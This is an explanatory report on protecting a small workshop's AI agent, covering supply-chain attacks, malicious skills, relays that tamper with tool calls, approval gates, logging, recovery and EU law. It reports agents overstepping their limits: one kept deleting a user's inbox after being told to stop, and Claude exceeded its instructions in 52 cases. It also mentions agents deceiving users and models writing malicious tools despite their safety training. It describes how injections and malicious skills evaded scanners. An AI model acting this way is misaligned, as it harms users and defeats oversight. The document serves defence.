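Snyk advises projects to accept trusted publishing only from one named set of build instructions on one branch. This is generally sensible, but it probably would not have stopped the attack on TanStack, because the stolen token came from the correct release process on the main branch. For the same reason, a user who checked for the expected build service would have found nothing wrong, as SLSA notes.

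Tests failed in both builds that released malicious packages, so the normal publishing step never ran, but new packages still appeared on npm. SLSA estimates that an alert for this mismatch would have revealed the attack within minutes. Package size was another sign. In Kurmi's comparison of two versions of one package, the malicious version had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times the size.

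An independent rebuild could have exposed the altered packages. Somebody else builds the package from the same public source on separate computers, then compares the hashes:

H(published package) = H(rebuilt package)

The altered cache would not have affected the second build, so the hashes would have differed. The comparison works only for reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file.

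The route into Cline that Adnan Khan described also used an altered cache. Short-lived tokens replace the kind of permanent token that the thief used, but they do not by themselves protect a release process that loads files from an unsafe build. The TanStack attackers needed a token for only a few minutes and published all 84 versions between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

### Tools on somebody else's computer

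The workshop's email server runs on its operator's machines, so the office PC has no server program file to hash. Even if the operator published signed code, the operator could run different code.

The operator could sign each response from the server. The signature on a response confirming that the server had sent one message to one customer would prove that the confirmation came from the operator and that nobody had altered it on the way. It would not prove that the server had sent only one message. If the customer's drawings turned up elsewhere, the owner would at least have a statement that the operator could not easily disown.

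Signed responses are more useful when the signer is honest but an intermediary, such as a relay between an agent and its model provider, is not.

### Responses signed by the model provider

Luo and colleagues built a defence called sign-c to stop relays from rewriting a model's tool calls. A program at the provider's end signs each response, and a small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts.

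A signature on the whole response would fail in practice, because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing. The signing program therefore reduces each response to the parts that determine the agent's actions. These are the tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and values, and the marker that shows why the model stopped. If κ is this reduction, q the request, c the part of the response that the agent acts on, s the session and t the turn, the program signs:

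b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

The program beside the agent recomputes b from what it received. It lets the agent act only if the result matches and the signature is valid. If a relay adds a second recipient to an email, κ(c) changes and the check fails. The session and turn numbers prevent the relay from reusing an old signed response. The program also signs the agent's outgoing requests so the provider can detect changes to them.

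A relay could remove the signature, so the program is set in advance to reject any unsigned response from this provider. It must get the provider's public key through a channel the relay does not control, such as directly from the provider's website.

Luo and colleagues tested the defence on altered responses and on ordinary traffic:

| Test | Result with sign-c | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 353 altered solutions to programming problems and 58 altered Django repairs | Rejected all of them | The best content detector found 30% of the altered solutions and 9% of the altered repairs |
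| AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6: the agent carried out the attacker's action | 0% | 74.6% without a defence |
| The same test: the agent completed the user's task | 80.9% | 87.2% without an attack |
| 694 honest responses | No false rejections | None given |
| Added time per response, median | 2.97 milliseconds | The model itself took 17.8 seconds |

The added time is 0.0167% of the time the model itself takes. Defences that inspect content without checking its origin did much worse. CaMeL, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, let through 50.1% of the attacks once the relay had adapted to it, and the agent completed only 37.9% of users' tasks.

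No false rejections in 694 responses is a good result, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The honest traffic included reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that arrive in pieces or relays that convert between providers' formats. The researchers ran the signing program themselves, and a provider would have to adopt it, or something similar, before its customers could rely on it.

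The signature doesn't cover free text, so a relay could still change the agent's closing remarks. But the wording of an email is part of a tool call, which the signature does cover, so the check would fail if a relay added a thief's bank account number to the email.

A signed tool call proves only what the model requested, so it would not have exposed the copying in postmark-mcp.

### Testing scanners with MalTool

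Scanning checks what a tool does, regardless of who released it. Static scanning examines code or text without running it. Dynamic scanning runs the tool in an isolated environment and watches its behaviour. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that static scanning cannot examine a remote tool whose code is unavailable.

To test scanners on a large scale, Hu and colleagues used language models to write malicious tools. They chose 13 harmful behaviours, including sending out stored credentials, planting false records in an agent's memory and slowing down a tool's responses. Their system, also called MalTool, prompted a model to write a tool with one of these behaviours. A verifier checked that the tool worked as intended and differed enough from earlier ones. If the tool failed either check, MalTool prompted the model again with a description of what had gone wrong.

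A successful malicious tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 US cents on average, depending on which of four commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced it. All four models produced malicious tools despite their safety training.

The researchers made 1,300 tools whose only function was harmful, 100 for each behaviour. They also collected 10,573 real tools from three public marketplaces. They added a harmful function to 5,727 of these and left the other 4,846 unaltered to measure how often scanners flagged harmless tools.

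The scanners included VirusTotal, a commercial malware-detection service, and two general code checkers, Bandit and Semgrep. Three others, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, were designed for agents' tools. Hu and colleagues found that existing methods often missed malicious tools and often raised false alarms.

False alarms matter because most tools are harmless. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and a marketplace has 1,000 tools, ten of them malicious:

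- Correct alarms: 10 × 90% = 9
- False alarms: 990 × 10% = 99

Only nine of the 108 alarms are correct. A marketplace that blocked every flagged tool would lose a tenth of its honest publishers. If its staff reviewed the flagged tools instead, they would have to read about twelve to find each malicious one.

Scanning is difficult partly because harmful and useful tools do many of the same things. An email tool has to send text to other computers, and some businesses want a blind copy of every message for their archive. A scanner may detect that a tool makes such a copy, but not whether the owner agreed to it.

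MalTool's malicious tools may be harder for scanners to detect than those in a real marketplace, because its verifier rejected tools that were too similar. Real attackers often repeat themselves. For example, Koi attributed nearly all the malicious skills in its first audit of ClawHub to one campaign. Repetition should make such skills easier to recognise, but it did not always help on ClawHub.

### Five skills that ClawHub did not block

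After researchers reported the malicious skills in February 2026, ClawHub began screening its skills with VirusTotal and another scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | What it did | Result of screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for users of TradingView, a service for traders | Directed the agent to instructions that installed a password-stealing program on Macs | "Pass" for one, no verdict for the other |
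| omnicogg, a connector for services such as Reddit and Spotify | Installed a similar program | VirusTotal found nothing; ClawScan's verdict was "in review" in Unit 42's text but "Pass" in its screenshot |
| money-radar, a financial adviser | Recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission | Not blocked |
| letssendit, a cryptocurrency scheme | Had agents pool money in the operator's wallet to drive up the price of a new token | Not blocked |

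The two TradingView skills closely followed the pattern of more than 300 skills in Koi's audit, including the false "prerequisite" that the agent had to install. The attackers had changed the server and the data-stealing program, but the text still followed the old template, which a scanner should have been able to recognise.

The omnicogg skill hid its instructions at the start of a file padded with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip files above a certain size, and a marketplace that treats a skipped file as clean will let such a skill through. It would be safer to reject any file that the scanner cannot read. The failure went beyond scanning, because the skill was still available in mid-May even though the security company JFrog had publicly identified it in March.

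The money-radar skill is the hardest of the five to catch. It fetched a list of about 60 financial products from a website each time somebody used it. Its publisher could change the list, and with it the agent's advice, without editing the skill. The skill's hash and signature would have remained valid, and a scan on the day of publication could not have covered later recommendations. An owner should treat such a skill like a remotely hosted tool, even though its files are on her PC.

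Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so the five cases do not give a rate of missed skills. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts responsible. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

Unit 42 recommends that users verify a skill's publisher, read its files line by line and check that its network connections match its documentation. The workshop's owner is unlikely to read code, but she could ask the contractor to check the connections. A skill for cutting plates has no obvious reason to contact a website.

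### Waiting before an update

Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 malicious TanStack versions within six minutes of publication, but it gives no false-alarm rate. The packages were fairly easy to spot because each contained an unexpected file of about 2.3 megabytes. The change to postmark-mcp added only one line, so a scanner had much less to detect.

An owner can benefit from other people's scanners by waiting before she accepts a new version. A week's delay would have kept out the malicious TanStack packages and Cline 2.3.0, which defenders caught on the day of release. It would have been slightly too short for postmark-mcp, because Koi published its warning eight days after the altered version appeared. It would also have failed against the skills.sh campaign, where the altered skills stayed up for three weeks.

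Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. The owner could install urgent security fixes at once and delay everything else, but that would give an attacker a reason to describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

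## Human approval of changes and actions

Somebody has to decide when a new version of a tool may replace the old one. The workshop's owner could also decide whether to allow individual emails and cutting jobs. Both kinds of decision need an approval gate, a point at which a change to the agent, or an action it is about to take, waits until a person allows it.

### Approving a change

Software teams usually approve changes through code review. One person proposes a change, and a colleague reads a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions and must accept the change before it takes effect. Some teams also require a second person to approve each release. If npm had held Cline 2.3.0 until another maintainer confirmed it from a separate account, the thief would have needed more than one stolen token.

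Software has to enforce the approval rule, because people can bypass a rule that is only written down. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, and someone bypassed it.

The workshop's owner cannot read code, but she can compare a list of changed files with the job she ordered. If she asked the contractor to tidy the layout of the daily report and the list includes the settings file, she can ask him why before she accepts the work. Once she accepts it, she can sign the files so that the PC rejects later changes.

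The two gates catch different kinds of rewiring:

| What somebody changes | Would approval of changes catch it? | Would approval of actions catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email adds a line to the instruction file | Yes, if the file cannot change without the owner | Yes, if the line leads to an action that needs approval |
| An update to a local email tool adds a blind copy | Only if somebody reads the code and notices | Only if the gate comes after the tool, at the mail provider |
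| The operator of a remote email tool alters it | No, because nothing changes on the office PC | The same for extra recipients; never for copies the operator keeps |
| A relay alters the model's tool calls | No, unless the change was a switch to that relay | Yes, if the altered call needs approval and looks wrong to the owner |
| Somebody switches off approvals in the settings | Yes, if the settings are behind the gate | No, if the harness runs the gate |
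| An altered arm server mills plates too thin | Only if somebody reads the code | Only if the screen shows the job stored on the controller |

Neither approval gate suits the agent's memory or its reports. The agent adds to both all day, and approving every line could take the owner as much work as writing them herself.

### What an action gate needs

An action gate protects the workshop only if it meets four conditions:

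1. It runs outside any code that an intruder may have changed.
2. It shows the exact action, not the agent's summary.
3. The action carried out is the one the person approved.
4. The person has the time and knowledge to judge it.

An instruction to the model does not meet the condition about where the gate runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An approval prompt from the harness is stronger, but the workshop's harness is on the office PC, where anyone who can edit the settings can turn the prompt off. The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. If the harness emailed approval links to the orders mailbox, an altered agent could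 open them.

The workshop could add a reliable approval step for email without buying anything. Least-privilege permissions would let the agent draft messages to new recipients but not send them. The owner could then open each draft on her phone and send it with her own login.

### Showing the exact action

Some approval screens display a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of files that agents damaged, found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports. In 31 of those, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

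A harmful action can look harmless even when the approval request shows the exact action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. The workshop could have the same problem if a quote for one customer contained another customer's drawing.

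Their remedy is a recorder that the agent cannot alter, which tracks where the contents of each file came from. If the agent makes a file z from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorder keeps the origins L of every input:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The quote would therefore still count as containing the other customer's drawing, whatever the agent called it. The rule is cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. When the recorder lacks information, the approval screen should show what is missing.

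Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to make twelve decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
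| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is less certain that arranging the facts helped, because only 20 people saw each screen and the results are compatible with no benefit. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

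An approval request for the robot arm is hard to make both exact and understandable, because a cutting job may contain thousands of coordinates, which the owner cannot judge. She needs a drawing of the cuts, with the metal, thickness and top speed. Software has to produce this drawing from the job stored on the controller. If the arm server made it from the customer's order, it would look correct even if the server had sent the controller a different job.

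### A recipient added after approval

Suppose the harness accurately shows the owner a reply to a new customer, with the correct text and one recipient, and she approves it. The harness passes the request on unchanged, but the email server has been altered and blind-copies a stranger, so the message sent is not the one she approved.

Hossain and colleagues would tie each approval to the details that the person reviewed, and check again if those details change. If a is the approved action, a′ the action about to happen and H a hash function, the rule is:

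carry out a′ only if H(a′) = H(a)

The comparison works only if it takes place after the server adds the stranger. The two hashes would match in the harness but differ at the mail provider, as long as the hash covers the blind-copy recipients. The draft on the owner's phone gives much the same protection without a hash. The altered server can put a stranger in the draft, where she can see the address, but it cannot add one after she presses "send". Her phone must send the version on its screen, in case the server edits the draft while she is reading.

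An approval should also work only once, or an altered robot arm server could reuse permission to cut one batch of plates to cut a second batch. It should also expire, because a job that was safe when approved may be unsafe hours later if somebody has moved a clamp.

Researchers have shown that approval screens can be manipulated so that the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

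Refusing a request can also fail to stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means if an agent can find another way. If the owner refuses to let an altered agent send a drawing to a new address, the agent might post it to a website instead. The agent's permissions must therefore block that upload too.

### How closely people look

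Claude Code offers unusually good evidence on approvals because so many people use it. Its users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Most of the requests behind the 97% approval rate were probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic tested how people treat dangerous requests by having 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replacing one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

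Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer called auto mode. The testers also risked little, because they were not working on their own projects. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain this way, since they risked just as little at the start.

Yan studied people outside the software industry, who are more like the workshop's owner. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Nearly all of them allowed one that many users would welcome, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%, and some participants let the agent read private messages or permanently delete a file.

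Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. People in the other two studies approved a far smaller share of unwanted actions. The tasks and participants differed, so no single cause explains the gap, but how often bad requests appeared may be part of it. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one unsafe request. The workshop's owner might go for years without seeing any, so she should expect to be no more attentive than the testers were.

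People also do poorly when the agent itself misleads them. In an experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the deception. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the task and are quick to check.

Some users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeatedly clicking "approve" may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

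### Choosing what to approve

Suppose the owner makes her agent ask before every step, including each email it opens and each line it adds to the report. On a busy day that might come to 500 requests:

- 500 requests × 10 seconds = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes
- 12 irreversible actions × 2 minutes = 24 minutes

Ten seconds is a realistic pace, as Yan's participants took about eight. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using one screen approved 55% of unsafe requests, and their median time was longer than ten seconds. People using the best screen took 33 seconds, and at that pace the owner would need more than four and a half hours for all 500 requests. With twelve requests, she can spend two minutes on each and still finish about an hour sooner than if she spent ten seconds on each of the 500.

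*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions outright and allows low-risk ones, so a person decides only on the rest. For the workshop, four kinds of action belong in that remainder:

| Action | Why it needs approval | What the owner should see |
|---|---|---|
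| Email to a new recipient | She cannot recall it, and it could carry customers' data out | Every address, the full text, and where the attachments came from |
| Payment, or a message with new bank details | The money may not come back | Payee, account number, amount and the total for the week |
| New arm program | It could ruin metal, hit a clamp or injure somebody | Drawing, metal, thickness and top speed, taken from the controller |
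| Change to permissions, settings or tools | It could remove the other gates | The old and new versions, and who proposed the change |

The workshop would usually need fewer than twelve approvals a day. Routine cuts that use an approved program and stay within the controller's limits would run without approval, and replies to existing customers would be sent without it. The owner accepts some risk by not reviewing those replies, which also can't be undone, to leave more attention for other actions.

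The weekly total for payments matters because an intruder can split a large payment into small ones. If only orders above 500 euros need approval, an altered agent could place five orders of 400 euros without approval.

Some actions should be blocked without asking the owner. The agent never has a good reason to raise the arm's speed limit, so always refusing is safer than asking her, because she might approve it by mistake. Yan's results support this. Some participants set a standing rule for each of four categories of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. The "ask" rules led to 199 requests for unwanted actions, and participants approved 133 of them. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions that they covered.

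An automated reviewer can help with requests that the owner does not see. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands testers faced, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Its decisions are based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its approval. An earlier version did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

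*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and AI reviewers that gave them little insight or control. Using fixed rules for most actions and having a person approve the few others would avoid that choice, though somebody has to write the rules.

### A last check or a formality

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand say that high-impact agent actions should require human approval, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026). The case for approval is strongest for irreversible actions. The owner also knows things that no rule contains, for instance that a regular customer never orders steel, or that a supplier would have telephoned before changing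 banks. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do consider a question carefully when it merits thought.

The argument against requiring human approval is that it can become a formality that shifts blame to the approver. For example, a company could connect an agent to its payments, have an employee approve 500 requests a day, and blame the employee when money disappears. The employee could not have examined the requests properly and may have had no way to see what was wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a related warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents may act faster than people can review. Feeling in control also does not ensure that people catch unwanted actions. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems, including the one in which they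 let through the most unwanted actions.

An intruder also benefits when approval is a formality, because the log then shows that the owner approved the harmful action. She can defend herself better if the approval gate keeps an exact copy of what it showed her.

Each argument is right about a different kind of approval step. A person who receives twelve clear requests, with two minutes for each and no penalty for refusing, can make a real decision. When an employer provides neither the time nor the information, the responsibility for a bad approval should stay with whoever designed the process. A business can check which kind of approval step it has by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request and counting how often the approver refuses it.

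### Stopping an arm after approving its plan

The owner may approve a cutting job after studying the drawing, the thickness and the speed. The job then runs for fifty minutes, during which a clamp can slip, a cutter can break, or an employee can reach past a gate that somebody wedged open. Even a perfect review of the plan could not have caught these events. An altered arm server could also change the job after approval if the controller does not compare the job it receives with the approved version.

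Asking the owner to approve each movement would not solve the problem. The arm makes thousands of movements in a job, and at 1.5 metres per second it could hit somebody before the owner had read the approval request.

The workshop therefore needs a way to stop the arm that does not depend on the agent, such as an emergency stop wired to the arm's safety functions. Sending the agent a message to stop may not work, as the researcher whose inbox was disappearing found, because the message is only another instruction. The NCSC's interim guidance on agents includes a "kill switch", according to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*.

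Operators also need to plan what the machine does after the stop. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) recommends that a failing agent should end in a known safe state. For email, that can mean sending nothing. Cutting power to the robot arm at once might leave a heavy part hanging or a cutter jammed in the metal, so its safe state depends on the machine and its load.

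Anyone in the workshop should be able to stop the arm without asking permission. Restarting it should require new approval from someone who has looked at the arm, because the sheet, clamp or cutter may no longer be in the position the approved plan relies on.

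## Detecting a change, recovering, and the duties in law

Anyone in the workshop who sees the arm move wrongly can stop it, but most changes to an agent have no such sign. To find them, the owner needs checks that don't rely on the agent's reports or on a program an intruder could have altered along with the agent.

### Comparing files with a saved copy

The owner can save a copy of the agent's files while she trusts them and compare the current files with it later. The comparison should show which files are changed, new or missing. It also has to include start-up commands and background services outside the agent's own folders.

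An intruder with administrator rights on the office PC can also alter any checking program that runs on it. Once a week, the contractor could instead start the PC from a separate drive, normally kept in a drawer, and run the comparison from there. The PC's own operating system would not be running, so it could not hide files from him.

The owner should keep several old copies, because if somebody altered a skill three weeks ago and her only copy is from last week, the files will match and the comparison will miss the change. The agent's memory will differ every time, so the comparison can only list the lines the agent has added. She can read these in a few minutes, and a note to copy every quote to an unknown address should stand out.

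A match proves only that a file has not changed since she saved it. If a tool was malicious from the start, her trusted copy contains the same malicious code, so the weekly comparison will not reveal it. Ox Security's figures suggest that this gap is large. She also cannot check the remote email server this way, because she has no file to compare.

Other people's discoveries can partly fill the gap. Carlsen-Phelan describes a daily check of a project's packages, including those installed long ago, against a public database of known malicious ones. The check may flag a package that it passed days earlier, because a scan has since identified it as malicious. He acknowledges that the database lags behind new releases, and it would probably never include code written only for this workshop.

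### Records the agent cannot change

To detect a tool that was malicious from the start, the owner has to look at what it does. The mail provider's log lists every recipient, and the robot controller's log lists every job. She can check both against the orders in her inbox. A cutting job at three in the morning with no matching order needs an explanation, even if the daily report looks normal. She should regularly copy both logs to a place that none of the agent's credentials give access to, because the mail provider deletes old entries and an intruder may be able to take over the controller.

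The harness keeps a more detailed log, but it is on the office PC, where an intruder could edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the two before hashing them. If somebody deletes a recipient from entry 12, h₁₂ changes, and so does every later hash. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the owner also needs to keep a hash somewhere else. Each evening at six she could save the latest hash and its entry number on her phone. If somebody breaks in the next morning and rewrites the previous day's entries up to that point, she can detect the change by comparing the recalculated hash with the one on her phone.

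The chain does not make an entry true, so it would faithfully preserve a false confirmation from an altered email server.

### Measuring for small errors

Some changes to a machine show only in what it produces. *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, published by Industrial Vehicle Technology International, reports an example from Sylvie Mbayin, who leads product cybersecurity at Danfoss Power Solutions. She says somebody could alter a farm machine's calibration so subtly that the only sign is a harvest 20% below expectation at the end of the season.

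The workshop can find such an error sooner if it records its measurements. Suppose the thickness of its plates normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. A single plate that is 0.1 mm too thin means little, since about one normal plate in 22 is at least that far off in one direction or the other. The average of five plates varies less:

0.05 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.022 mm

If that average is 0.1 mm off, it is about four and a half standard deviations from normal, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 batches. This assumes that the plates vary independently, but plates from one sheet often share an error, so the real odds are less extreme. A worn cutter could also cause the shift, so the owner would still have to find the cause.

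### The order of recovery

An owner who finds a stranger's address in the mail log does not yet know which part of the agent somebody has changed, so she should treat all of it as suspect, including the arm server.

1. Stop the arm with its emergency stop. An injury is the one harm that she could not put right afterwards.
2. Cut the agent's access by disconnecting the office PC from the network and switching it off. The agent can then send no more emails or cutting jobs.
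3. Preserve the evidence. The contractor copies the whole disk, and the owner downloads the logs from the mail provider and the controller. Repairs would overwrite the traces of what changed and when.
4. Revoke the credentials from a phone or another clean device. These include the mail token, the arm server's login and every password saved on the PC, because a thief's copies work even when the PC is off.
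5. Erase the PC and rebuild the agent from a trusted copy. Somebody who only removes the files that look wrong may miss one.
6. Check the settings that the rebuild did not replace, since one of them could change the new agent in the same way.
7. Review the mail and reports from the affected period. A customer may be about to pay into a thief's account.
8. Inspect the parts made in that period, including those already delivered, because a customer may be relying on a plate that is too thin.

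The worm that Fogel described threatened to delete the user's files if anyone cancelled the token it had stolen. It cannot do so while the PC is switched off, so the owner can cancel the tokens as soon as the PC is off. Doing this while the contractor is still copying the disk gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. Switching the PC off does destroy anything held only in its working memory, which a specialist investigator might have wanted.

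She should not wait until the PC is working again to take the seventh step. If the log shows that customers received a false bank account number, she should call them that afternoon.

The sixth step mattered in the skills.sh case because removing the malicious skills from the registry did not delete installed copies. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs warned users they would not be safe until they had deleted those copies themselves. For the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, Carlsen-Phelan recommends searching every project on the computer for start-up commands that the user did not add, and for editor tasks that run when somebody opens a folder. The workshop also has to check the mailbox's filters, the list of permitted recipients and the limits stored on the robot controller. If the contractor opened the same project on his laptop, he has to check the laptop too.

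Regular comparisons shorten the review. At forty emails a day, a weekly comparison leaves at most 280 messages to check, and a monthly one about 1,200. But this holds only for changes the comparison can detect. If a tool was malicious from the start, the affected period begins on the day of installation.

Before the arm returns to work, it should cut a test piece from scrap metal behind a closed gate, and somebody should measure the result.

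### What the Machinery Regulation requires

European Union law puts most of the duties concerning such changes on manufacturers. The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains the text. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", includes these requirements:

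- Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. This includes remote devices that communicate with it.
- Software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements "shall be adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption".
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and provide this information "at all times in an easily accessible form".
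- The machine must "collect evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software". The same applies to changes to its software or configuration.

The first requirement fits the workshop's office PC well, since a job from an altered arm server should not be able to create a hazard. Section 1.2.1 adds that manufacturers must design control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

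The evidence requirement is of limited use to the owner because it covers software installed on the machine, and the arm server is on the office PC. The manufacturer therefore probably doesn't have to ensure that a change to the arm server leaves a trace. Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload. The log's only stated purpose is to prove conformity when a national authority asks, so the owner should find out before buying an arm whether she could read it herself.

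The new requirements do not apply to an arm the workshop already has, because machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must meet the 2006 directive instead.

### When the workshop becomes a manufacturer

A firm that only uses a machine does not have the manufacturer's duties, but the regulation's definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. If the owner buys a bare arm, a spindle and a fence separately in 2027, and the contractor joins them into a cutting cell, the workshop would probably be the manufacturer of the cell and would have to meet section 1.1.9 itself.

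Altering a finished machine can also bring new duties. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Connecting an agent to an arm does not automatically meet this test, but it might if the arm could now start unattended and the contractor had to add a light barrier and connect it to the safety controls. Baker McKenzie notes that people who modify machines will have to assess the risk.

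Article 5 lets each member state set its own rules to protect people who install or use machines, so the workshop's everyday duties towards its five staff depend on the country it is in.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that these duties apply only to manufacturers, whatever their size, and cover products already on the market.

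Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who takes over the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates. A theft like the one at Cline could therefore have to be reported, if the product is within the Act's scope.

Suppose the company that sells the workshop's arm server learns at nine on a Monday morning that a thief has released an altered version. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires it to send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a full notification by nine on Thursday. The final report is due within a month of that notification or, for an exploited flaw, within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

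The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that the incident occurred, which may be later than the owner would like. The manufacturer may make a prompt assessment first. It must also inform affected users, but Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* lists no deadline in hours for this. The authorities could therefore know about the altered version before the workshop does.

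Many skills and MCP servers fall outside these duties because the Act does not cover free and open-source software that nobody earns money from. The Act also relies on manufacturers to report honestly, and the publisher of postmark-mcp would have been unlikely to report himself.

The workshop has no duty to report under this Act. It also cannot yet report voluntarily through the new EU platform, because voluntary reporting comes in a later phase (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). It may still have a duty under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, if the stolen emails contain personal data. A business has to notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

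### Whether the AI Act reaches the arm

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. After the 2026 Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, this article does not apply directly to AI in machinery.

The workshop's agent may not be high-risk. For a product such as a robot arm, the high-risk category covers AI that is a safety component or the product itself, and only if an outside body must assess the product. The Omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as automation or quality control. But AI counts as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". Whether the workshop's agent is high-risk therefore depends partly on the arm's safety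 functions. If the gate and speed limit protect people whatever the agent requests, a failure of the agent should not endanger anyone.

Article 15 of the AI Act would not apply even to a high-risk system in the robot arm, because the official text on EUR-Lex moves machinery to a part of the Act's annex for which only a few other articles apply. Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 instead oblige the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

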